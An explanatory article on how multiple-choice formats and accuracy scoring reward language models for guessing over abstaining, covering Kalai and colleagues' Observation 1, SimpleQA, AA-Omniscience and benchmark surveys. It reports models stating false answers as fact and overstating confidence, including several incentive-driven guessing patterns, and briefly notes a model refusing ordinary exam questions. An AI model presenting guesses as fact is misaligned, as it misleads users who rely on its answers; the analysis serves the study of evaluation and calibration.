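# Forced single-answer formats and overconfidence in language models

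## What forces a model to give one answer

A forced single-answer format requires the test-taker to commit to one answer and gives no credit for expressing doubt. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare large language models, take this form. The usual marking rule, accuracy scoring, gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer, a blank or an "I don't know". Educators call it number-right scoring and have long objected that it encourages students to guess. Critics of its use on language models claim that it penalises both abstention (declining to answer) and calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often the model is right). These two claims need different evidence.

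A single-answer format leaves out the probability a model assigns to each option. For example, one question in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, is how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The options are (A) GLUT4 transporter proteins carry it in, (B) it enters only when insulin is present, (C) the enzyme hexokinase brings it in, and (D) monocarboxylic acid transporters carry it in. Suppose a model assigns 40% to A, 30% to B, 20% to C and 10% to D. If instructed to give one letter, it answers A, which is correct. A reader can infer that A ranked first and therefore had a probability of at least 25%, but the answer would be the same if A had ranked first with 26% or 97%. The reader cannot tell that the model gave its answer a 60% chance of being wrong, that B ranked close behind A, or that D had a low probability.

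A test's response mode and scoring rule determine how much of those beliefs it reveals. The response mode is what the test-taker may answer, and the scoring rule is how answers earn points. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of ways to mark multiple-choice tests, takes both terms from education research. For language models, the prompt usually sets the response mode and the metric sets the scoring rule. Under elimination scoring, for example, the model crosses out options that it thinks are wrong. It earns a third of a point for each wrong option removed, but nothing if it removes the right one. With beliefs of 40/30/20/10, crossing out C and D has an expected score of 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47. Crossing out B as well amounts to choosing A and lowers the expected score to 0.40. The best response therefore reveals that the model considers both A and B plausible. If the response mode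 asks for a probability on every option, the model can report all four numbers.

### Four sources of force

The most obvious way to force a model to give an answer is to leave "I don't know" off the list of options. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that two difficult multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, do this. Some tests do include the option, such as BBQ, which tests for social bias. One of its questions asks which of two people seen running from an explosion planted the bomb, and "I don't know" is the right answer because the question doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that chooses it is giving the correct answer and has not necessarily expressed any doubt of its own.

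An instruction to pick one letter is a weaker constraint, because a model can disobey it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tried several wordings, from asking the model to select one of the listed options to asking it to "only give a single letter". Stricter wordings generally produced fewer refusals, but Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model Meta released in 2023, still declined to answer about half of a set of survey questions on public issues.

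Software differs in how it handles replies that break the required format. LatticeFlow's *String Equality (Multiple Choice)*, the documentation of one commercial scorer, says that output which does not unambiguously match one of the choices is marked incorrect and flagged as invalid. A model that replies "A or B, I can't tell which" to the glucose question therefore gets zero, as does a model that replies D, though the flag lets a tester count such replies afterwards. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects a capital letter as the target and pairs its multiple-choice questions with a matching scorer. UK AISI tells testers who want to read replies another way to write their own code. Other software doesn't use written replies and instead takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability.

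The last source is the score alone. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, has no option list, and its grader puts unanswered questions in a category of their own. A model is free to abstain. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy but makes more than three times as many errors. Developers often report accuracy as the main SimpleQA result, contrary to its creators' intentions. Guessing is the best strategy under that metric because only an attempted answer can earn a point.

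Most tests combine several of these pressures, and removing one leaves the rest. Adding "I don't know" to the options on an accuracy-scored exam lets the model abstain, but abstaining still scores zero unless the scoring rule also changes.

### Scoring by option likelihood

Software that reads off the likeliest option leaves a model no room to abstain whatever the prompt allows. A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software uses those probabilities as follows:

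1. It gives the model the question and the lettered options, ending with the word "Answer:".
2. It takes the model's probabilities for the next token.
3. It discards all of them except those for A, B, C and D.
4. It records the letter with the highest remaining probability and compares that letter with the answer key.

In symbols, the recorded answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(a \mid \text{prompt}).$$

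Suppose the model is about to write "I don't know". It puts 90% on the token "I", and 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% on the letters A, B, C and D. The software records A, the most likely of the four letters, just as it would if they had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Some software also rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to one. Both cases then produce the same numbers, and the record doesn't show that the model put 90% on "I".

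*What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, which runs that ranking of open models, describes a case where the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", which is not among the options. The original MMLU code still awards the point, because the correct letter is more probable than the other three. HELM, Stanford University's test suite, requires the model to generate the letter, so it marks the same model wrong. Yet the two programs gave LLaMA-65B, a Meta model from 2023, nearly the same score, 0.636 and 0.637. Both put five worked examples before each question, which makes off-list words less likely, so cases like "Zygote" were probably rare. A third program, EleutherAI's test harness as of January 2023, compared the probabilities of each letter followed by its full answer text and gave the same model 0.488.

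A related method omits the answer letters. The model sees the question without its options, and the software computes how probable each answer text is as a continuation. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, so testers correct for length, for instance by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, recommends keeping this form available for small models without instruction training, which perform poorly with lettered lists. It also notes that the method cannot properly handle "none of the above". The phrase has nothing to refer to because the prompt does not show the other options.

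Option-likelihood scoring is still in use. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, part of the harness's current documentation, lists it as "multiple_choice", although EleutherAI's *task configuration* page gives text generation as the default. The method suits open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, could not apply it to Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Models that reason in writing before they answer are also a problem, because the likeliest first token comes before the reasoning. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) says it is unclear how pure likelihood scoring could work for them. For the leading commercial systems, the pressure to answer therefore comes mainly from option lists, instructions and scores.

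### When the likeliest letter is not the written answer

Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's first-token probabilities and its written reply give different answers. They asked six Llama 2 and Mistral chat models the same questions, recorded the letter with the highest first-token probability, and used a trained classifier to identify the option each model chose in its written reply. On the survey questions, the two answers differed 66.2% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, the smaller model's answers differed on 51.4% of questions, and its accuracy was 41.0% by text and 34.9% by first token. For the three Mistral models, the answers differed on between 9% and 15% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was nearly the same by either method.

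Refusals account for part of the gap, because first-token scoring can record an answer even when the model declines to give one. Llama2-7b-Chat declined every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, yet was still scored as having given answers. Wang and colleagues attribute these refusals to safety training, so they are not evidence that the model was admitting ignorance.

These models are now old, and later work has both repaired the method and found new faults in it. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two failures. The most likely first token may not be one of the answer options, or it may be one but mean something else, as when "A" opens the sentence "A possible answer could be C". To address both, they begin the model's reply with a phrase that calls for a letter.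 On MMLU, this raised the score of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 33.9% to 72.1%, but that of Qwen-2-7B only from 68.9% to 69.1%, so the size of the problem varies greatly between models. Prefilling also makes the format more coercive, because the letter reflects the model's choice more faithfully only by leaving the model even less opportunity to write anything else.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in newer models. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model, began by answering the quoted question instead. It gave the five permitted numbers a combined median probability of about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup>, but the software still returned a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts ranked right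 answers above wrong ones no better than chance (0.493, where 0.5 is chance). Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the figure to 0.615. The failure depends on a prompt with two competing instructions, so it does not discredit ordinary MMLU scores. It does affect some measurements of confidence, and Guo and colleagues traced a similar fault in the default settings of lm-polygraph, a library for estimating how sure a model is of its answers. They recommend checking how much probability the model gives the permitted options before trusting any score computed from them.

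### Abstention, calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

A model abstains when it declines to answer, including when it asks for more context. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion, and none abstained. A wrong letter on a multiple-choice exam that requires an answer is an error, but it is less clearly a hallucination, because the model could not mark it as a guess.

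A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that answers a hundred questions like the glucose one with 40% confidence and gets forty right is perfectly calibrated on those questions, even though most of its answers are wrong.

A claim that a model is badly calibrated means little without the method used to measure its confidence. A tester can use the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, ask it for a percentage, or ask for a phrase such as "somewhat high". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared such methods on MMLU. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11 with option probabilities, 0.41 with stated percentages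 and 0.45 with phrases.

Overconfidence is confidence, whether stated or shown by choosing to answer, that exceeds the actual rate of being right. The word covers three faults:

- answering when abstaining would be better;
- stating too high a probability;
- wording a guess as fact.

A model that is right on 40% of questions like the glucose one can answer when it should abstain, report too high a confidence, or word its answer too firmly, and it can make each error without the others. Suppose that a right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point, and abstaining scores zero. The reply "Possibly A, about 40%" has honest wording and an accurate number, but answering has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model should have abstained. Under accuracy scoring, the same reply has no fault. If the model instead replies "My guess is A, about 70%" under accuracy scoring, it is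 still right to answer, and the wording makes clear that A is a guess, but the number is 30 points too high. If it states flatly that glucose enters through GLUT4 transporters, yet gives 40% when asked how sure it is, only the wording is at fault.

A model's hallucination rate also does not determine its calibration error. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that always answers wrongly and attaches 0% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but they count every answer as a hallucination despite the warning, partly because some users ignore warnings. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence never hallucinates and has the worst possible calibration error.

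Accuracy scoring penalises abstention directly, because a model that abstains gives up the chance of scoring a point by guessing. On the glucose question, a model gets one point for answering A whether it assigned A a probability of 40% or 97%, and stating that probability doesn't change the score. Accuracy scoring can therefore harm calibration only indirectly, through what models learn when developers train them on these scores or use the scores to choose between them.

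## Why guessing beats abstaining under accuracy scoring

Under accuracy scoring, guessing can raise a model's score and cannot lower it, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues state this formally as "Observation 1" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of their 2026 paper, and call the proof "trivial". The assumptions determine which tests and models the result covers.

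### Observation 1 and its proof

For a question $c$, let $R_c$ be the set of plausible responses, which Kalai and colleagues assume is finite. Let $A_c$ be the responses in that set that abstain, such as "I don't know". A binary grader $g_c$ gives every response either 0 or 1. It gives 0 to all abstentions and 1 to at least one other response. The test-taker knows the question, the possible responses and the marking rule, but not which response earns the point. Its beliefs about that are a probability distribution $\rho_c$ over the possible graders, each of which amounts to a possible answer key. Observation 1 is that, whatever those beliefs are, no abstention is among the responses with the highest expected score:

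$$A_c \cap \arg\max_{r \in R_c} \mathbb{E}_{g_c \sim \rho_c}[g_c(r)] = \varnothing$$

The proof has four steps:

1. An abstention scores 0 under every possible answer key, so its expected score is 0.
2. Any other response scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it has probability p of being right, its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.
3. Every possible answer key gives a point to at least one response that is not an abstention. The probabilities of being right, added up over all such responses, therefore come to at least 1.
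4. A list of numbers that adds up to at least 1 cannot consist entirely of zeros. At least one response has a positive probability of being right, and its expected score is higher than an abstention's.

On the glucose question, the model's probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so its best answer has an expected score of 0.4. Abstaining would score 0.4 points less on average. In general, abstaining lowers the expected score by the probability that the model's best answer is right.

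The expected score in this proof is based on the model's beliefs, which may be wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception can score below that expectation, and even below chance. It still cannot score lower than it would by abstaining, because a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore call guessing a dominant strategy, meaning that it scores at least as well as abstaining whatever the answer key is.

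Guessing does not beat abstaining on two kinds of question. In BBQ, the bias test described earlier, "I don't know" is often the right answer and earns a point. Other questions have no right answer, such as one asking for the birthday of a person who never existed. If the grader gives no credit for pointing this out, every response scores zero, so guessing only ties with abstaining.

### Listed options and open questions

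A model needs no knowledge to benefit from guessing on a multiple-choice question. If it picks one of n options at random, its expected score is 1/n, or 0.25 with four options, wherever the right answer is in the list. If it always answers "A", its score is the share of questions whose right answer is A.

An open question has no list of answers to pick from. Observation 1 guarantees that some response has a chance of being right, but the model must also be able to produce that response. Ravikumar (2026) writes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that on MMLU, which is multiple choice, a random guess beats abstaining even if the model has no idea. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems with numerical answers) and HumanEval (coding problems graded by tests), an attempt beats abstaining only if the model has "any signal above noise". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the condition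 as a non-zero probability of being correct.

A guess's chance of being right depends on what the question asks for. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the preprint, uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right because there are only 365 dates to choose from. A blind guess at the title of a dissertation has practically no chance, because there is no such list of possible answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title, and all three were wrong.

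*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark in which 32.8% of answers are dates and 24.1% are people. Question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", so that each question had a single answer. This also makes guessing easier. A model that can place an event within a twenty-year period has a 5% chance of naming the right year by picking one at random.

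### A test of 100 questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model knows the answers to 60 and has no idea about the other 40. It can leave those 40 blank or guess at random:

| What the model does with the 40 | Right | Wrong | Blank | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Each guess adds a quarter of a point on average, so 40 guesses add ten. The number of lucky guesses varies, with a standard deviation of

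$$\sqrt{40 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4}} \approx 2.7,$$

and the final score falls between 65 and 75 about 95% of the time. The model would have to miss all 40 guesses to gain nothing, which happens about once in 100,000 tests.

Kalai and colleagues make the same comparison between "Model A", which signals uncertainty and never hallucinates, and "Model B", which is similar but always guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher. Guessing can also put a less knowledgeable model ahead. A model that knows 65 of the 100 answers and abstains on the rest scores 65. It has less than a 2% chance of outscoring the guesser that knows only 60, and it would have to know 70 to match the guesser's average score.

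The gain from guessing depends on how likely the guesses are to be right. If the 40 uncertain questions were all like the glucose one, with a 40% chance of being right, guessing would add 16 points on average instead of ten. If they were open questions about strangers' birthdays, it would add about 0.1 points on average, and nine times out of ten it would add nothing. The gain also shrinks as a model learns more. A model that knows 95 of the 100 multiple-choice answers gains only 1.25 points on average by guessing the other five. A search engine also leaves a model fewer questions to guess at, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

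### The measured case on SimpleQA

The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, tabulated in the previous section, show how this works on open questions. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points lower than that of o4-mini, which answered almost everything. Over the whole test, o4-mini gave about 200 more right answers and about 2,400 more wrong ones, or twelve extra errors for each extra right answer. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini.

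Because these are two different models, the comparison reflects both what they know and how willing they are to guess. GPT-5-mini could have closed the gap by answering the questions it left unanswered and getting just over 7% of them right. It probably could have done this, since it overtook o4-mini when Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining would earn nothing. OpenAI had earlier published different figures for the pair, with the same ranking. In those results, GPT-5-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong and left 52% unanswered, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and left 1% unanswered.

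Wei and colleagues wanted a model to get as many questions right as it could without attempting those on which it was not confident. They therefore reported how often models were right on the questions they attempted, alongside overall accuracy. Their results for older models include the same kind of reversal:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
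| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right more often when it answered. GPT-4o-mini attempted almost everything but still scored far below Claude 3 Opus, which declined to answer two questions in five. Guessing changes the ranking only between models whose knowledge is fairly close. Wei and colleagues selected questions that OpenAI models had got wrong in at least one of four attempts, which leaves more room for guessing than a typical set of factual questions would.

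### Why the argument does not cover calibration

Observation 1 compares answering with abstaining and doesn't cover how confident the model is when it answers. Accuracy depends only on the model's top choice, so a model that assigns four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% gets the same score as one that assigns them 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

Suppose three models each take 100 questions like the glucose one. The first answers all of them with 40% confidence and gets 40 right. The second gives the same answers with 97% confidence, so it also gets 40 right. The third has the same candidate answers and confidence as the first but abstains below 50% confidence, so it answers nothing. The first two both score 40, even though the first is perfectly calibrated and the second overstates its chances by 57 percentage points. The third scores zero, 40 points less than if it had answered. Accuracy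 scoring penalized the third model for abstaining, but the first two models' confidence did not affect their scores.

Accuracy scores don't measure whether a model is calibrated, so Wei and colleagues tested this separately. They asked each model for its best guess and the percentage chance that the guess was right. The models consistently overstated their confidence.

Expressing doubt in words also often makes no difference to the score. A copy of a SimpleQA grading prompt on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, includes the instruction that "hedging and guessing are permissible". Its examples of replies to mark correct include one that names Barack Obama's daughters and then adds that the speaker is not sure and would have to double check. According to EvalScope's *simple qa*, the documentation for another program that runs the test, hedging is likewise allowed if the reply includes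 the correct information.

Other ways of expressing doubt do lose the point. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. Under the rules of Wei and colleagues, a reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect. A vague reply gets no credit either, even if it is true, because it does not contain the full answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "sometime in autumn" when the question asks for a date.

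On SimpleQA, a single right answer earns full credit even with an honest "I'm not sure" attached. This makes the usual complaint about accuracy scoring too broad. Kalai and colleagues write that binary evaluations give no credit to answers that appropriately express uncertainty, which is true of abstentions, vague answers and answers split between two candidates. They acknowledge in their preprint that sorting every reply into correct, incorrect or "I don't know" is a simplification, and that people also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions.

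### Whether models behave this way

Observation 1 describes the best policy for a test-taker that knows the marking rule and wants the highest score. A language model may not have information about the rule and may not be optimising for anything on the test, so its behaviour can be very different from that policy.

Guessing is the best policy under accuracy scoring, but models do not reliably follow it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA, and reports the percentage of right answers. This gives every model the same reason to guess. Yet when given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

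Observation 1 does not strictly apply to a bare question, because the question does not reveal how the tester will mark it. The incentive to guess therefore has to reach the model some other way. The usual proposal is that developers train models on accuracy scores or use those scores to choose between models, but this is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues also prove results about errors that arise when a model first learns to predict text, but those errors have a different cause.

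*Paper close reading* (2026), a LessWrong forum post commenting on the preprint, raises a related difficulty. If developers train models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing, it is unclear why the leading commercial models hallucinate less while their scores keep rising. Part of the explanation is that models can also gain points by learning more answers. In the 100-question example, a model that learns ten more answers and abstains on the remaining 30 scores 70, which equals the guesser's expected score, and makes no errors. A developer whose models are learning quickly can let them abstain and still raise their scores, though abstaining gives up some points.

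The commentary also repeated the preprint's opening example, which asks for Adam Kalai's birthday only if the model knows it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both abstained. DeepSeek's default chat model gave a wrong date three times in a row, as an earlier DeepSeek model had done for Kalai and colleagues, but it abstained once the prompt offered that option. One question is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that models under similar benchmark pressure differ widely in how readily they abstain.

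### When a guess is the right answer

Guessing is reasonable on an exam that doesn't penalise errors. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer until 2016. *Paper close reading* notes that the test no longer appears to penalise guessing, and advises students who are running out of time to answer every remaining question at random. MMLU doesn't penalise wrong answers either, so it is just as reasonable for a model to guess.

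Accuracy scores can be fairer when every model guesses. In the 100-question example, the model that knew 65 answers lost to the one that knew 60 because only the weaker model guessed. If both guess, their expected scores are 73.75 and 70, which ranks them correctly, although luck will still put the weaker model ahead about one time in eight. On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began encouraging guessing on its test by adding an instruction that describes the exercise as "a guessing game, not a test" and requests a single best guess. It chose the wording after trying nine versions on twelve models, and retired the scores measured without the instruction. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining to answer fell from 15% to under 1%.

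The new scores are better for comparing what models know, because they depend less on how readily each model guesses. They give almost no information about whether a model can tell when it should abstain. Epoch AI considers admitting ignorance better than giving a wrong answer, but it prefers the plain percentage because it is easier to interpret.

Kalai and colleagues worry that guessing spreads beyond exams. They write in the preprint that language models are "always in 'test-taking' mode", because developers evaluate them mainly with tests that penalise uncertainty. *Paper close reading* raises the question of whether developers could train a model to guess only on multiple-choice tests. Epoch AI's results suggest that this kind of separation is possible, since models guessed when told that guessing was wanted, though they had often declined to answer when given only the question. The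 results do not settle how a model should treat an ordinary user's question, which rarely comes with marking instructions.

Some users may also want a guess. Xing, writing for The Conversation, argues that people want systems that answer any question confidently, and that the business incentives of consumer AI therefore work against reducing hallucinations. This gives a reason to expect guessing to persist, but it doesn't show that guessing serves users well. That depends on how much harm an error does. Someone trying to remember the name of a film can check a wrong suggestion in seconds, so the error does little harm. Kalai and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a model invents an elevator's capacity limit. Accuracy scoring counts a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention in both cases.

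A user who wants a best guess may also want to be told that it is a guess. "Possibly A, about 40%" gives the user an answer and a reason to check it, while "A" gives only the answer. If A is right, both replies earn the same point on a test that accepts hedged answers. The demand for best guesses is therefore a reason to reward models for answering, but not for leaving out their uncertainty.

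## Which benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know"

Accuracy scoring matters most if developers compete on tests that use it. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues read the marking rules of ten influential evaluations. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth probably gave it less credit than it gave an answer with factual errors. By late 2026, one prominent ranking had replaced nearly all of its tests. It no longer includes multiple-choice exams, and one of its tests now penalises wrong answers, but most of the others still score an abstention as zero.

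### The ten evaluations

The ten evaluations came from four leaderboards. HELM Capabilities, which Stanford lists first among its HELM rankings, combined five existing tests. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard combined six, three of which were also in HELM Capabilities. The other two leaderboards each rank models on a single test of their own. SWE-bench has 2,294 programming problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in fields from mathematics to the humanities.

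Stanford's team looked for tests that were recent, clear, widely used, reproducible and still hard for the best models. Hugging Face had similar criteria and also considered whether questions might have leaked into training data. Neither list, as Kalai and colleagues report it, includes how a test treats uncertainty.

| Evaluation | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | The right option from a list | None |
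| GPQA | The right option from a list | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The right option or an exact match, depending on the task | None |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | The right answer | None |
| MATH, Level 5 | The right answer to a competition problem | None |
| Omni-MATH | An answer equivalent to the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right answer | None |
| SWE-bench | A code change that solves the problem | None |
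| IFEval | Text that follows the instructions | None in practice |
| WildBench | A high grade from a language model, out of 10 | Probably 3 or 4 points |

Of these tests, only MMLU-Pro and GPQA force a choice from a list. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question where MMLU has four, so a random guess scores 0.1 points on average instead of 0.25. A model that guessed at random on all 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions would still get about 1,200 right.

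MATH and Omni-MATH don't provide answer choices, so blind guessing scores almost nothing. On AIME, a similar mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guesses on all 30 problems from 2025 would average 0.03 correct answers. The incentive is instead to submit a solution even when the model has only moderate confidence in it.

SWE-bench also gives zero to both a failed code change and an admission that the model could not find the fault, although a programmer who had to review the failed change would probably prefer the admission. On Humanity's Last Exam, no reported score had reached 30% when Kalai and colleagues checked. Every model therefore earned nothing on more than 70% of the questions and would have scored the same if it had declined to answer those questions. The exam's creators also publish a calibration measure, but it doesn't affect the accuracy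 score.

IFEval is the weakest example of the nine. It asks for text that follows a set of instructions, such as a summary of at least 300 words with no commas, and such a task rarely calls for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think a grader is unlikely to accept that reply, but they don't rule it out.

### Why WildBench's credit doesn't help

WildBench uses real conversations between people and chatbots, and a language model grades each reply. Under the grading instructions, poor replies that don't meaningfully help the user get a 3 or 4, and fair replies with some faults, such as factual errors or hallucinations, get a 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" may get a 3 or 4, which is lower than the grade for a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

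If they are right, WildBench discourages abstention more strongly than accuracy scoring does. A model that is certain to be wrong loses nothing by abstaining under accuracy scoring, but could lose at least a point on WildBench. This inference comes from reading the instructions, not from grading replies. A judge that identified an answer as false might also rate it unhelpful and give it the same 3 or 4 as an abstention.

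Many of the other tests also use language models as judges, for instance to recognise that 1.5 and 3/2 are the same number. Kalai and colleagues note that these judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which makes guessing more attractive. If a judge accepted 5% of wrong answers, a model that was always wrong would still average 0.05 points per answer, while abstaining would score zero.

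### Limits of the survey

Kalai and colleagues chose these tests for their influence, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some accept "I don't know", including BBQ, a bias test on Stanford's safety leaderboard. Hugging Face stopped updating the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025.

Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming hallucination partly on how the whole field tests its models. But the marking rules are public, so other researchers can check the survey. Developers also published results on many of the surveyed tests. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and AIME, and OpenAI had published results for GPQA, MMLU, MATH, IFEval, Humanity's Last Exam and a version of SWE-bench.

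### AA-Omniscience

A benchmark can instead score a wrong answer lower than an abstention. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, introduced such a test in *AA-Omniscience*. They cited the preprint by Kalai and colleagues as part of their reason for it.

The original benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has a short, exact answer, and the tested model has no search engine or other tools. The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer, but to make it clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

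A second language model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, and the answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that it isn't certain of the value without checking a source counts as not attempted. The score, the Omniscience Index, is

$$\text{OI} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a},$$

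where $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. The index runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. Since a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, answering pays only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt doesn't give the size of this penalty, so the model knows only that abstaining is better than an error.

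The benchmark is also more lenient than SimpleQA towards a model that offers two candidates. In one grading example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. A model that says it doesn't know, but that the answer could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, is graded as not attempting the question and isn't penalized.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. The table gives results for four models. The hallucination rate, $i/(p+i+a)$, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Figures marked with a tilde are approximate and were calculated from the published figures.

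| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ~31% | ~49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | ~39% | 64% | ~0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | ~22% | 26% | ~−6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | ~49% | 81% | ~−10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but scored higher because it also made fewer than half as many errors. Larger open models tended to answer more questions correctly, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

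A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a whole one. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The negative scores also partly reflect how hard the questions are. On an easier set, the same models would score higher without being any better at recognising what they don't know.

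According to Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy on the original questions later rose to 57%, achieved by GPT-5.5. In October 2026 the company launched version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 it had already published, and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. It also renamed the index the "net score".

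At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. That put it eight points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on net score, even though its accuracy was about nine points lower. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

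### Net scores in developers' own reports

Developers have also begun to use this kind of score. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing that includes a "net score" giving 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They consider this arguably better than plain accuracy, but doubt that a single penalty suits every situation.

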